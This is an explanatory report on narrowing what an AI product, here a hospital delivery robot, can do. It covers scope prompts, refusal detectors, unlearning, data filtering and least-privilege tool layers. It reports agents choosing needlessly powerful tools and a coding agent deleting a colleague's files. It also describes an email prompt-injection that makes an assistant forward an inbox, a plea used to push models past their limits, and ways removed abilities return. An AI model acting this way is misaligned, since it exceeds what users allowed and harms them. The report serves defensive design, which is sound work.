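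The researchers told each model in a prompt that it supported staff in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must not give specific directives. They asked first about preventive care, then about an emergency such as a stroke, a severe allergic reaction or an opioid overdose. They ran each of the five scenarios five times on each model.

All the final answers about preventive care stayed within the limit. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52 percent of the time. A much longer prompt, with 48 examples copied from the FDA's guidance, did not change the overall rates. The researchers had also prepared a plea from a desperate intern to get the models to give device-like advice, but they rarely needed it. GPT-4 gave such advice less often after the plea, in 80 percent of cases with the short prompt and 68 percent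 with the long one.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own example of Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose. But many of the suggestions were sound, such as giving naloxone to reverse an overdose, and a bystander with no other help might be better off hearing them. The rule required the models to withhold useful information from someone dealing with a life-threatening emergency, so it was much harder to follow than an instruction to avoid trigonometry.

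The sample was small, and repeating five scenarios is weaker evidence than testing 25 different ones. The models date from 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that other prompts might have worked better. An integrator should therefore treat the percentages as a reason to test emergencies separately, since the same prompt had worked on routine questions.

In four of its ten answers about preventive care in two of the scenarios, Llama-3 first displayed device-like advice and then quickly replaced it with an apology, apparently because an output filter ran after the text had begun to appear. If the robot spoke its answers aloud, the patient would hear the advice before the filter removed it.

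Suppliers' models have also become less likely to add a warning. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) asked successive models 500 medical questions and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025. An integrator that wants a disclaimer has to add its own.

### A detector with a limit on wrong refusals

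An integrator can build a separate detector instead of relying on the model to decline, and can choose how many proper requests the detector may refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with a probe in *SCOPE*. They find the layer of the model where proper and out-of-scope requests are easiest to tell apart, then train a simple classifier to score each request.

To set the threshold, they use a method called *conformal calibration*. They score *M* proper requests that played no part in the training and place the threshold so that only a chosen share, *ε*, scores above it. If future proper requests come from the same source, the chance of refusing one is at most

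*ε* + 1/(*M* + 1)

With *ε* at 1 percent and 999 calibration requests, the limit is 1.1 percent. The guarantee does not cover out-of-scope requests, so the detector may miss any number of them.

The detector missed more out-of-scope requests when their subjects were closer to the permitted ones. It refused all of them when separating film reviews from translation material, and 94 percent when separating travel questions from banking questions. In the hardest test, where the permitted requests covered 38 banking topics and the out-of-scope requests covered another 39, it refused only 4 percent of the out-of-scope requests. That was no better than chance, since it had refused 6 percent of ordinary film reviews in a control test. In a separate comparison on Llama 2, a detector of the same type gave the out-of-scope banking request the higher score in 96 percent of pairs, so the setup matters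 a lot.

Li and colleagues also tried scores that measure how unusual a request looks. These did slightly better on the banking topics, where they caught at most 18 percent. But when another model reworded proper banking requests without changing their meaning, the scores led to refusals of 73 to 100 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for the simple classifier. A detector of unusual wording might therefore stop the nurse who asks about "the stuff for bed nine's chest". The guarantee doesn't cover the reworded requests, because they no longer come from the same source as the calibration set.

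The integrator can also monitor the detector's decisions for signs that the traffic has changed. Li and colleagues keep a running total that starts at 1, rises by a fixed factor with each refusal and falls by another with each acceptance. Suppose the detector should refuse 5 percent of proper requests, and the integrator wants to know if the rate has reached 20 percent. Each refusal multiplies the total by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each acceptance by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the refusal rate never exceeds 5 percent, the total has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the integrator watches. Reaching 20 shows that refusals have become too common, but a person still has to find out whether users are asking for new things or rewording the same requests.

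### What refusals cost

Most requests to a narrow product are probably proper, so even a low rate of wrong refusals can affect many people. Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests, of which 2 percent are out of scope, and a filter catches 96 percent of those but wrongly refuses 1 percent of proper requests. The filter would stop 1,920 out-of-scope requests and wrongly refuse 980 proper ones.

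- Of the 2,000 out-of-scope requests, the filter catches 1,920 and lets 80 through.
- Of the 98,000 proper requests, it refuses 980.

The filter wrongly refuses about 12 users for every out-of-scope request it misses, and a third of its refusals are mistakes. If only 0.2 percent of requests were out of scope, 84 percent of refusals would be mistakes with the same filter.

The filter prevents 1,920 out-of-scope answers but causes 980 wrong refusals, so it does more good than harm if an out-of-scope answer is at least 0.51 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Writing a poem probably isn't that bad compared with leaving a nurse unable to find a patient's medicine, but giving wrong advice about insulin is far worse. The integrator can therefore set a strict threshold for medicines and a loose one for everything else.

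The published results would be easier to compare if the models were tested on the same traffic. The figures for the small model are refusal rates for new kinds of request, while those for the larger models come from plain exam questions.

| Model and method | Out-of-scope requests answered | Proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, system prompt | 1,160 | 9,800 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | 1,440 | 980 |
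| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 420 | 9,800 |
| Mistral 7B, probe | 180 | 18,620 |
| GPT-5, system prompt | 32 | 931 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, system prompt | 2 | 5,135 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, system prompt | 97 | 186 |

The tests used different requests, so the small model can be compared only roughly with the others. The probe looked strong on refusals but would turn away nearly a fifth of legitimate users. GPT-5's figure of 32 would rise to 733 if every out-of-scope request were disguised. Claude Opus 4.1's figure of 186 is based on about two wrong refusals in 1,050 questions, so few that the true figure could be close to 600.

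Lei and colleagues combine answering in-scope questions and refusing out-of-scope ones into a single score, with equal weight for each. Mistral (24B) had the highest score among the open models in their main English comparison, although it refused 27 percent of in-scope questions. Few integrators would choose it for a product where 98 of every 100 requests are in scope.

### Why "guardrail" is a misleading word

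Companies often call all these methods guardrails. The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) examines whether this idea is too simple and how lessons from safety engineering could make risk controls for AI more specific. The metaphor can mislead because a roadside barrier is separate from the car and works the same way whatever the driver intends. A system prompt works only if the model follows it, and a trained refusal is part of the model it is supposed to restrain.

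Safety engineers usually prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they add a physical or technical barrier, and they rely on instructions and warnings last. The best way to stop the robot from editing patient records is to give it a connector with no edit function. For spoken advice, a fixed menu comes next, because it limits what the robot can say regardless of what the model produces. Learned classifiers and probes rank lower because they make mistakes at a rate the integrator can only estimate. Prompts and trained refusals rank below those, and a notice asking patients not to seek medical advice from the robot comes last.

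Layers help if they fail on different requests. If the integrator adds a second filter with the same error rates as the first, and their mistakes are independent, the number of out-of-scope requests that get through falls from 80 to about three, while wrong refusals rise from 980 to about 1,950. If both filters learned from similar examples, they may miss the same disguised questions, and the hospital would get many of the extra refusals but little extra protection. A layer that works differently, such as a limit on what the robot can say about medicines, is more likely to catch what a filter misses.

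### Declining to use an ability is different from lacking it

Prompts and external filters don't change a model's weights, so its abilities stay the same. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but Delcourt and colleagues note that people can often manipulate fine-tuned models into recovering what the original model had learned.

An agent that usually refuses questions outside its task can still be able to answer them, and a single lapse can make it refuse far less often. Lei and colleagues had a human resources agent built on Llama-3.3 answer one disguised off-task question, then asked it others in the same conversation. The agent had previously refused 69 percent of disguised questions, but after the first lapse it refused only 3 percent, even though its weights had not changed.

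Circuit breakers are a less clear-cut case, because gibberish output looks more like inability than refusal. But Yunis and colleagues trained them as a small set of weights added to the original ones, so anyone who has both sets can leave out the added weights and get the original model back.

The difference matters less if the model runs on the integrator's servers and users can only send it messages. It matters more if a robot carries the weights on board, because someone who steals the robot could remove the model's refusals and keep its abilities.

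## Experiments on removing abilities or choosing a smaller model

Someone who steals a hospital robot can't easily bring out an ability that its model never had. Developers don't need a filter to block such an ability, and an attacker gains nothing by rewording the request. Engineers have removed unused functions from ordinary software for years. Removing abilities from a language model is much harder, and some methods that seem to remove an ability only hide it.

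### Stripping unused code

*Debloating* means automatically removing code that a program does not use, including working code that other customers need. *Coverage-Based Debloating for Java Bytecode* (2020) describes a tool that records which parts of a Java program run and deletes the rest. The paper reports that 60.1 percent of classes, the units in which programmers organise Java code, were unnecessary, and that the tool could remove 20.3 percent of third-party libraries completely.

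*Combined Static Analysis and Machine Learning Prediction for Application Debloating* (2024) lists seven tools that removed between 20 and 97.8 percent of either a program's code or its "gadgets", fragments of existing code that an attacker can string together. The tools' developers used different benchmarks, so the figures don't show which tool is best.

Machine-learning software contains a lot that can be removed. In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) examined 15 containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. They ran each container on one job, such as serving an image classifier, logged the files it opened, and deleted the rest. This shrank the containers by 36 to 80 percent. The three they tested for performance were as accurate as before and took about as long to run.

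The deletions also removed 66 to 99 percent of each container's known vulnerabilities. Across all 15 containers, some of which started from the same package, the total fell by 76 percent, from 19,977 to 4,713, but the number rated critical fell by only 21 percent, from 250 to 197. Most of the critical flaws were evidently in files the programs used, which debloating has to keep.

The method also depends on the job the engineers record. If they logged a week of normal deliveries, the tool might delete the code that handles a lost network connection. Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues first tried another tool, which broke the containers by deleting libraries they needed.

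Deleting whole files leaves unused code inside the files that remain. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, examined more than 300 shared libraries from four machine-learning frameworks. They cut GPU code by up to 75 percent and CPU code by up to 72 percent.

None of this changes what a model can do. Even if an integrator deleted most of the software around the robot's model, the robot could still advise on doses, because that ability is in the weights.

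### Five ways to get a narrower model

| Method | How it works | Who can use it | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model | The model learns from examples of the task | An integrator with enough data and computing power | It may not learn skills that depend on broader training |
| Distillation | A "student" model learns to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's outputs | Anyone with access to the teacher's outputs, if the supplier's terms allow it | The student may need a lot of data to match the teacher |
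| Pruning | Engineers delete parts of a model, then retrain what is left | Anyone with the weights | Performance drops at first, but retraining can restore much of it |
| Unlearning | Further training makes the model do badly on chosen material | Anyone with the weights and suitable examples | Related abilities may suffer |
| Data filtering | Engineers take the material out before training begins | Usually the supplier | Nearby subjects may suffer slightly |

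An integrator that rents a closed model can't prune it, and can't make it unlearn anything unless the supplier offers that service. It can choose another model or try distillation. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) notes that several suppliers prohibit customers from using a model's outputs to train competing models. A delivery robot's model might not count as a competitor, but the integrator would need to check.

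### Why narrow skills can need broad training

The most obvious way to avoid unneeded abilities is to train a new model only on the task, but *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes a case where this fails. Networks had to work out whether certain positions in a string of zeros and ones held an odd or even number of ones. Four easy puzzles each used four different positions, and a hard puzzle used all 16.

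Of 40 networks trained on all five puzzles, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained only on the hard puzzle did. A network trained on all five probably solves the four easy puzzles first and then combines the answers, so it never has to tackle 16 positions at once.

Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can depend on broad training, but it does not show whether answering questions about deliveries is such a skill.

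#### Cutting a general model down

If broad training is necessary, an engineer could train a general model and then prune it. To decide which neurons to delete, Michaud and colleagues give each neuron *g* a score:

*s*<sub>*g*</sub> = |average of (*L* − *L*<sub>*g*</sub>)|

Here *L* is the network's error on an example of the wanted task, and *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is its error on the same example with neuron *g* switched off. A low score means the task hardly depends on that neuron. The engineer deletes the lowest-scoring neurons first, then briefly retrains the network to repair the damage.

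In one experiment, researchers took networks that had learned two separate families of puzzles and deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover skill at one hard puzzle. They could often recover some skill at the other family too. The two skills shared neurons, to an extent that varied with the network's random starting weights.

One remedy was to train the network further on the wanted puzzle, with a penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. This concentrated the wanted skill in fewer neurons. In the network shown, retraining could then no longer recover the unwanted skill, regardless of how many neurons were deleted.

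The researchers also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise in Python code. For a given size and quality, pruning and retraining took much less data than distillation or training a new model. But after a moderate amount of retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores. If the model's Python ability had been confined to separate neurons, choosing which neurons to delete by score should have worked better.

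Armstrong and colleagues did find neurons specific to computer code, using a different method, but switching them off also damaged mathematics. In both cases, the skills were too mixed together to remove one without harming others. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models only on Python, so the experiment shows how to make a smaller Python model, but not whether that model has lost its medical knowledge.

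### Would a small model do?

An integrator can also start with a small model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that small models would be enough for most of what agents do. It defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

According to this argument, much of the work agents use models for is repetitive, and each result has to be in the exact format that the next program expects. A general model can write in many formats and will occasionally choose the wrong one. Fine-tuning a small model on the right format may take only a few hours on a graphics processor.

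The paper also explains how to make the switch:

1. Record the agent's calls to the large model, except those that involve talking to people.
2. Remove personal and confidential data. About 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough.
3. Group the calls into recurring tasks.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Fine-tune it on the examples, possibly by distilling the large model.
6. Repeat as people's use of the product changes.

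The exception in step 1 matters for the hospital robot. A small model could probably turn "bed 9" into a database query, but the recipe does not cover understanding a nurse who asks about "the stuff for bed nine's chest". The paper recommends that products needing open conversation keep a large model and use it sparingly.

#### The case for broad understanding

Critics reply that a larger model's broader understanding of language helps even with narrow tasks. The paper answers that the studies behind this view compare models of the same design and ignore fine-tuning. It adds that agents break their work into pieces so simple that broad understanding helps little.

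That last answer works for a database query but not for the nurse's question, which the robot has to understand before it can break the task into pieces. The puzzle experiment also partly supports the critics, since narrowly trained networks never learned the hard task. Michaud and colleagues connect the dispute to an unsettled question about how models work. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should be able to copy the ones they need into a small model, but if its intelligence comes from one general method, a narrow model may never match it.

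Rathi and Radford (2026) provide evidence that small models suit simple sorting tasks. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they needed a classifier to mark the medical words in a text. They scored candidates from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed words and false alarms. A general-purpose language model with 395 million parameters scored 0.812 on their test set. A pair of models they had trained on educational web pages, with 122 million parameters in total, scored 0.880. Replacing half of the training text with medical papers barely changed the pair's score (0.877), so its design and the quality of its training text probably mattered more than specialising in medicine.

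Small models may be less suitable for conversation, since cheaper models often stayed on task much less well than leading ones in Lei and colleagues' tests. An integrator might therefore use a small classifier to spot questions about medicines and a larger model to talk to nurses.

#### Small does not mean narrow

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that small models are good enough, citing Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters that writes code as well as models with 30 billion. But a delivery robot does not need to write code, so the same result shows that a small model can have many capabilities its product does not use. Fine-tuning the model on deliveries would not reliably remove them. Distillation has the same problem if the student is an existing small model, because the student may keep abilities it already had. The integrator still has to list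 what the new model can do.

### Unlearning, and how abilities come back

Unlearning tries to take a chosen ability out of a finished model. One method, *gradient difference*, adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L*<sub>retain</sub> − *L*<sub>forget</sub>

*L*<sub>retain</sub> is the model's error on material it should keep, and *L*<sub>forget</sub> is its error on material it should lose. Because of the minus sign, training rewards mistakes on the unwanted material. Other methods push the model towards random guesses on that material or scramble its internal activity when it processes it.

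In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested three methods for removing abilities from small models they had trained themselves. They tried to remove Korean from a model that knew English and Korean, and multiplication and division from another that could also add and subtract. On arithmetic, the random-guess method left the model 80 percent accurate at addition and subtraction and 1.3 percent accurate at multiplication and division. However, the removed abilities returned quickly when the researchers trained the models on that material again.

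The team then tried to create ideal conditions for unlearning. They trained a model on English alone, then adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the English-only model almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs. All three models now behaved almost identically. But when the team trained each one on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, because its weights had kept something useful that did not show in its outputs.

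This suggested the remedy of unlearning first and then distilling the result into a new model. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it does not inherit weights in which the old ability might survive. Models trained this way regained the lost abilities much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never had them.

Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation:

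new weights = (1 − *α*) × old weights + *αβ* × random noise

When *α* is 0, nothing changes, and when *α* and *β* are both 1, the student starts from scratch. Higher values of *α* made the abilities slower to return, but the repair took more computing. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted retraining as well as a new model trained on perfectly filtered data did, and producing it took 60 to 80 percent as much computing. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model, the method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88 percent. The researchers suspect they repaired that model too briefly, using text equal to only 0.015 percent of its original training data.

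Most of these experiments used very small models and abilities with clear boundaries, such as Korean. Questions about medicines overlap much more with questions about delivering them, so an integrator should expect unlearning to do more damage in the robot than it did in these experiments.

Conversation can also bring back a removed ability, without any retraining. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked models to correct themselves or questioned them during a dialogue. Knowledge that had seemed gone when models were asked single questions often returned. Stronger unlearning appeared to hold up better, but often because the model had become rigid, not because it had forgotten. This matters for the robot because patients can keep talking to it, even though they can't retrain its model.

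### Leaving material out of the training data

A supplier can avoid having to remove an ability by never teaching it to the model. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine, chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text and used their classifier to find the medical words. In one version, these words stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced the words with a blank marker. They also tried deleting whole documents.

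Blanking out words worked best. The largest model trained this way handled medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were deleted. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Those with word-level filtering did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other subjects.

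The filtered models still answered health questions. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another gave a coherent but false answer about dry lips. A robot that lacks medical knowledge could therefore be more dangerous than one that has it, if it still tries to answer. However, a filtered model could still learn to decline. After the same refusal training, the model with blanked-out words refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without whole medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

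The effects of filtering also lasted longer than those of unlearning. Rathi and Radford retrained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained on text with words blanked out needed 13 times as much medical text as one that had learned medicine and then unlearned it.

#### A larger test

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. A keyword search flagged suspect documents, and in one version a classifier rechecked some of them. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

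The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, but the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge. Filtering is therefore useful for an integrator, which might otherwise restore an ability by accident while fine-tuning a model on its own delivery records.

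Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Similarly, a robot that had never learned about insulin could still advise on doses if its record connector gave it a patient's prescription. Adding circuit breakers made the filtered models less able to use supplied passages, but no combination of defences tested withstood retraining and a supplied passage together.

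The main drawback of filtering for integrators is that they rarely train models from scratch. They can choose a filtered model if a supplier offers one, but a supplier with thousands of customers has little reason to leave out medicine because one of them makes delivery robots. Suppliers are more likely to filter out subjects that almost no customer needs.

### Gone or only hidden?

Yoon and colleagues want researchers to use the term "machine unlearning" only when they can name a standard of comparison. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the part to remove. Unlearning has succeeded if the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on *D* without *F*:

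Dist(unlearned model, retrained model) ≤ *τ*

Dist is a chosen measure of how much the two models differ, and *τ* is the largest difference the tester will accept.

By this standard, the lowest test score is not always the best. A model that was never trained on medical text should get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If a model gets none right because it refuses them all, it may still contain the knowledge. A retrained model may also answer correctly because the same fact appears elsewhere in its training data.

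An integrator, by contrast, usually wants the robot not to advise on doses, wherever the model learned about them. Yoon and colleagues would call this controlling the model's behaviour, and they accept that it is often enough. But if the integrator or its supplier claims that the ability itself is gone, they need stronger evidence than a list of questions the model failed to answer.

The experiment with the bilingual model shows why even matching outputs don't prove that an ability is gone. The tester also has to try to retrain the ability, and compare how long this takes with how long it takes a model that never had it, because almost any model can learn a subject with enough training. If both take equally long, the ability was probably gone, but if the altered model learns much faster, some of it was still there.

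The tests should also include new problems that call for the same ability. If a supplier removes a set of worked dose calculations, the model may fail on those but still solve others, because it learned a general method from the removed ones. Rewording the questions, asking them in other languages and holding long conversations can expose abilities that a short test would miss.

Retraining a large model just for comparison may cost too much. Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the supplier introduced the material, and stating how it differs from the ideal. Usually only the supplier can run the retraining test, so the buyer of a closed model has to ask for the results.

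The integrator still has to test the finished robot, because its abilities can come from sources other than the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that testing a model does not establish that an ability will remain absent when the model can use outside information or after it is updated. A drug leaflet in the hospital's database could supply information the model lacks, and the supplier's next version of the model might have learned it again.

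## Limiting tools and physical components

A supplier's update could give the hospital robot's model a new ability, but the model still couldn't change a patient's record without a connection to an edit function. A language model only produces output, such as a request to look up patient 4417, and ordinary software has to carry out the request. If that software has no edit command, a request to edit a record fails, whatever caused the model to produce it.

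The same goes for passwords. Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, no matter how it reasons.

### Surplus functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, uses the term *excessive agency* for the weakness that lets a model's bad output lead to a damaging action. According to OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the cause is usually too many functions, too many permissions, too much autonomy, or a combination of these. The document's main example is an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. An attacker sends a message with instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it, and the assistant follows them.

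| Surplus | In the email assistant | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | The mail tool can send messages as well as read them | Use a tool that can only read |
| Permissions | The assistant's login allows sending | Log in with read-only access |
| Autonomy | Messages go out without anyone checking them | Have the user press "send" on every message |

Any of the three would stop the theft. The first two protect better because they make sending impossible, while the third depends on the user reading each message before pressing the button.

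Functions and permissions are easy to confuse because both limit what a tool can do. An edit command in the robot's record connector is a surplus function. If the connector's hospital account is allowed to save changes, that is a surplus permission, even if the connector currently has no edit command. An integrator should remove both, since the supplier might add an edit command in the next version.

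OWASP also warns against open-ended tools. If an agent saves a file with a tool that runs any command on the computer, it can run every other command too. A tool that only writes files would do the same job. OWASP puts activity logs and hourly limits on actions lower on its list because they reduce the damage without preventing it.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for products built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion for the new list. An integrator can use the ranking to decide what to look at first, but not to estimate how likely its own product is to fail.

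### Leaving the choice to the agent

An integrator who gives an agent both weak and powerful tools cannot count on it to use the weak ones where possible. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many mainstream models chose a more powerful tool than the task required, or switched to one after a weaker tool failed temporarily. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), six of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time across 544 scenarios.

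Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same number of scenarios on eight models. Adding this information to the tool descriptions reduced how often agents chose needlessly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, it mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. The best combination of labels and instructions raised the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool from 18.8 to 51.1 percent.

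*When Lower Privileges Suffice* used simulated tasks deliberately chosen so that any one of several tools would be enough. A real product may offer fewer such choices. But if the delivery robot never needs the powerful tool, the integrator can leave it out.

### Building a least-privilege layer

Leaving out tools is only the first part of least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what details the agent may fill in, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent may pass to another agent. For the hospital robot, an integrator could build the layer in five steps.

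1. Write a narrow interface. For the record connector, this could be a porthole wrapper with one command, "find bed". The interface is *typed*, meaning that it accepts only a patient number in the right format, so the model can't slip in a sentence or a database command. Diagnoses never reach the model because the command returns only a ward and bed.
2. Limit the details, or *arguments*, of each command. "Find bed" should work only for patients who have a box on the robot, and "send message" only for the wards on its route.
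3. Keep the credentials outside the model and make them expire. The layer logs in to the hospital's systems itself, with a pass that lasts perhaps ten minutes. If somebody steals the pass, it soon stops working.
4. Check every command against fixed rules and block anything they don't explicitly allow. The same command in the same circumstances should always get the same answer.
5. Ask a person before doing something irreversible. A nurse might have to scan a badge before the robot releases a box of medicine.

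Ordinary access systems often stop at the first step, so the second is easy to miss. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a person's account with another service without learning the password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that OAuth permissions normally cover a kind of operation, such as making a transfer, rather than the particular transfer the user wanted. An agent given permission to make transfers so it can pay the electricity bill might therefore also be able to send money to a thief.

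Software for building agents can have the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let developers limit which tools a model can use, but by default they did not check whether each call, with its actual arguments, was authorised. An integrator using one of them would have to add the fourth step itself.

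A layer can also fail by blocking too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly denied requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks prevented. It also notes that the field has no agreed criteria. If the robot's layer rejected a patient number because someone had typed a space in it, a nurse might lose time looking for a medicine that was already on the ward.

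### Progent: rules that can shrink on their own

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of this kind for general assistants, whose permissions have to change with each task. The layer's rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and a call that matches no rule fails.

In one example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs to read mail and post to Slack, so a language model proposes new rules.

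A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, the change needs approval, while a change that only removes permissions takes effect at once. For example, when the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent can automatically narrow the rule to allow messages only to that name. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attempt fails because no rule allows the agent to send email, and adding such a rule would need approval.

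Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without a defence and 1.0 percent of the time with Progent. On a second set of tests, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. They report that agents maintained their success rate on legitimate tasks in both sets. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools before the agent started, let more attacks through and disrupted more legitimate work because it ignored the arguments of tool calls.

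These results came from a setup that automatically approved every request for more permission, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6 percent of rule changes there needed approval, so the reviewer would have had few to check. But this result depends on the assumption that the reviewer would never make mistakes such as allowing payments to any recipient, which a tired employee might do.

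Progent checks only tool calls, so it would not stop harmful text, such as the robot telling a patient to double a dose. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The risk from updates matters less for a narrow product. A delivery robot does the same job every day, so its integrator can write the rules once and turn off automatic updates.

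### MiniScope: finding the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the permission groups that services such as Gmail already define and calculates the smallest set that covers a given task. The agent submits a plan, MiniScope works out which permissions the plan requires, and the user approves any that are new. MiniScope holds the user's credentials and forwards only permitted calls.

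The calculation uses ordinary mathematics and no language model, and MiniScope added only 1 to 6 percent to the time a task took. When language models chose the permissions instead, the leading commercial models found the smallest set 70 to 83 percent of the time and open models 20 to 34 percent. Agents that used language models this way also took much longer, about 20 seconds on the most complex tasks compared with about 5 for an agent with MiniScope.

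Zhu and colleagues then examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more permissions than their advertised actions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra permissions let it change and delete mail, although the connector offered only reading. An integrator can check for the same problem by comparing what a connector's login permits with what the product does with it.

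MiniScope often asks users for confirmation. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18 and 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. People who see that many prompts may start approving them without reading. Its permission groups are also fairly coarse, since permission to send Slack messages normally covers everyone in the workspace. The evaluation measured permissions, speed and user effort, so it provides weaker evidence of resistance to attacks than Progent's does.

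### When a model checks the permissions

Fixed rules suit products whose tasks are known in advance. Coding agents, which write and run software for users, get such varied requests that some products use a second language model to approve or block the agent's actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

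The main tests were 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each had a reference answer that defined what the agent was allowed to change. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The reference answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned this limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

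The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. The checkers approved 54 percent of them in Claude Code, 93 percent in Codex and 80 percent in Qwen Code. They also blocked 10 to 37 percent of authorised actions on the same tasks, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the checkers could distinguish authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

However, for 132 of the 143 actions, the checkers had almost no way to know the rule that the agent had broken, because it appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. Yang and colleagues therefore added a *scope statement* to each request, for instance that the agent could delete only files owned by Alex and belonging to a particular project. They then had the checkers judge the recorded actions again, with and without the statement.

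| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Out-of-scope actions approved: with scope statement | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: with scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

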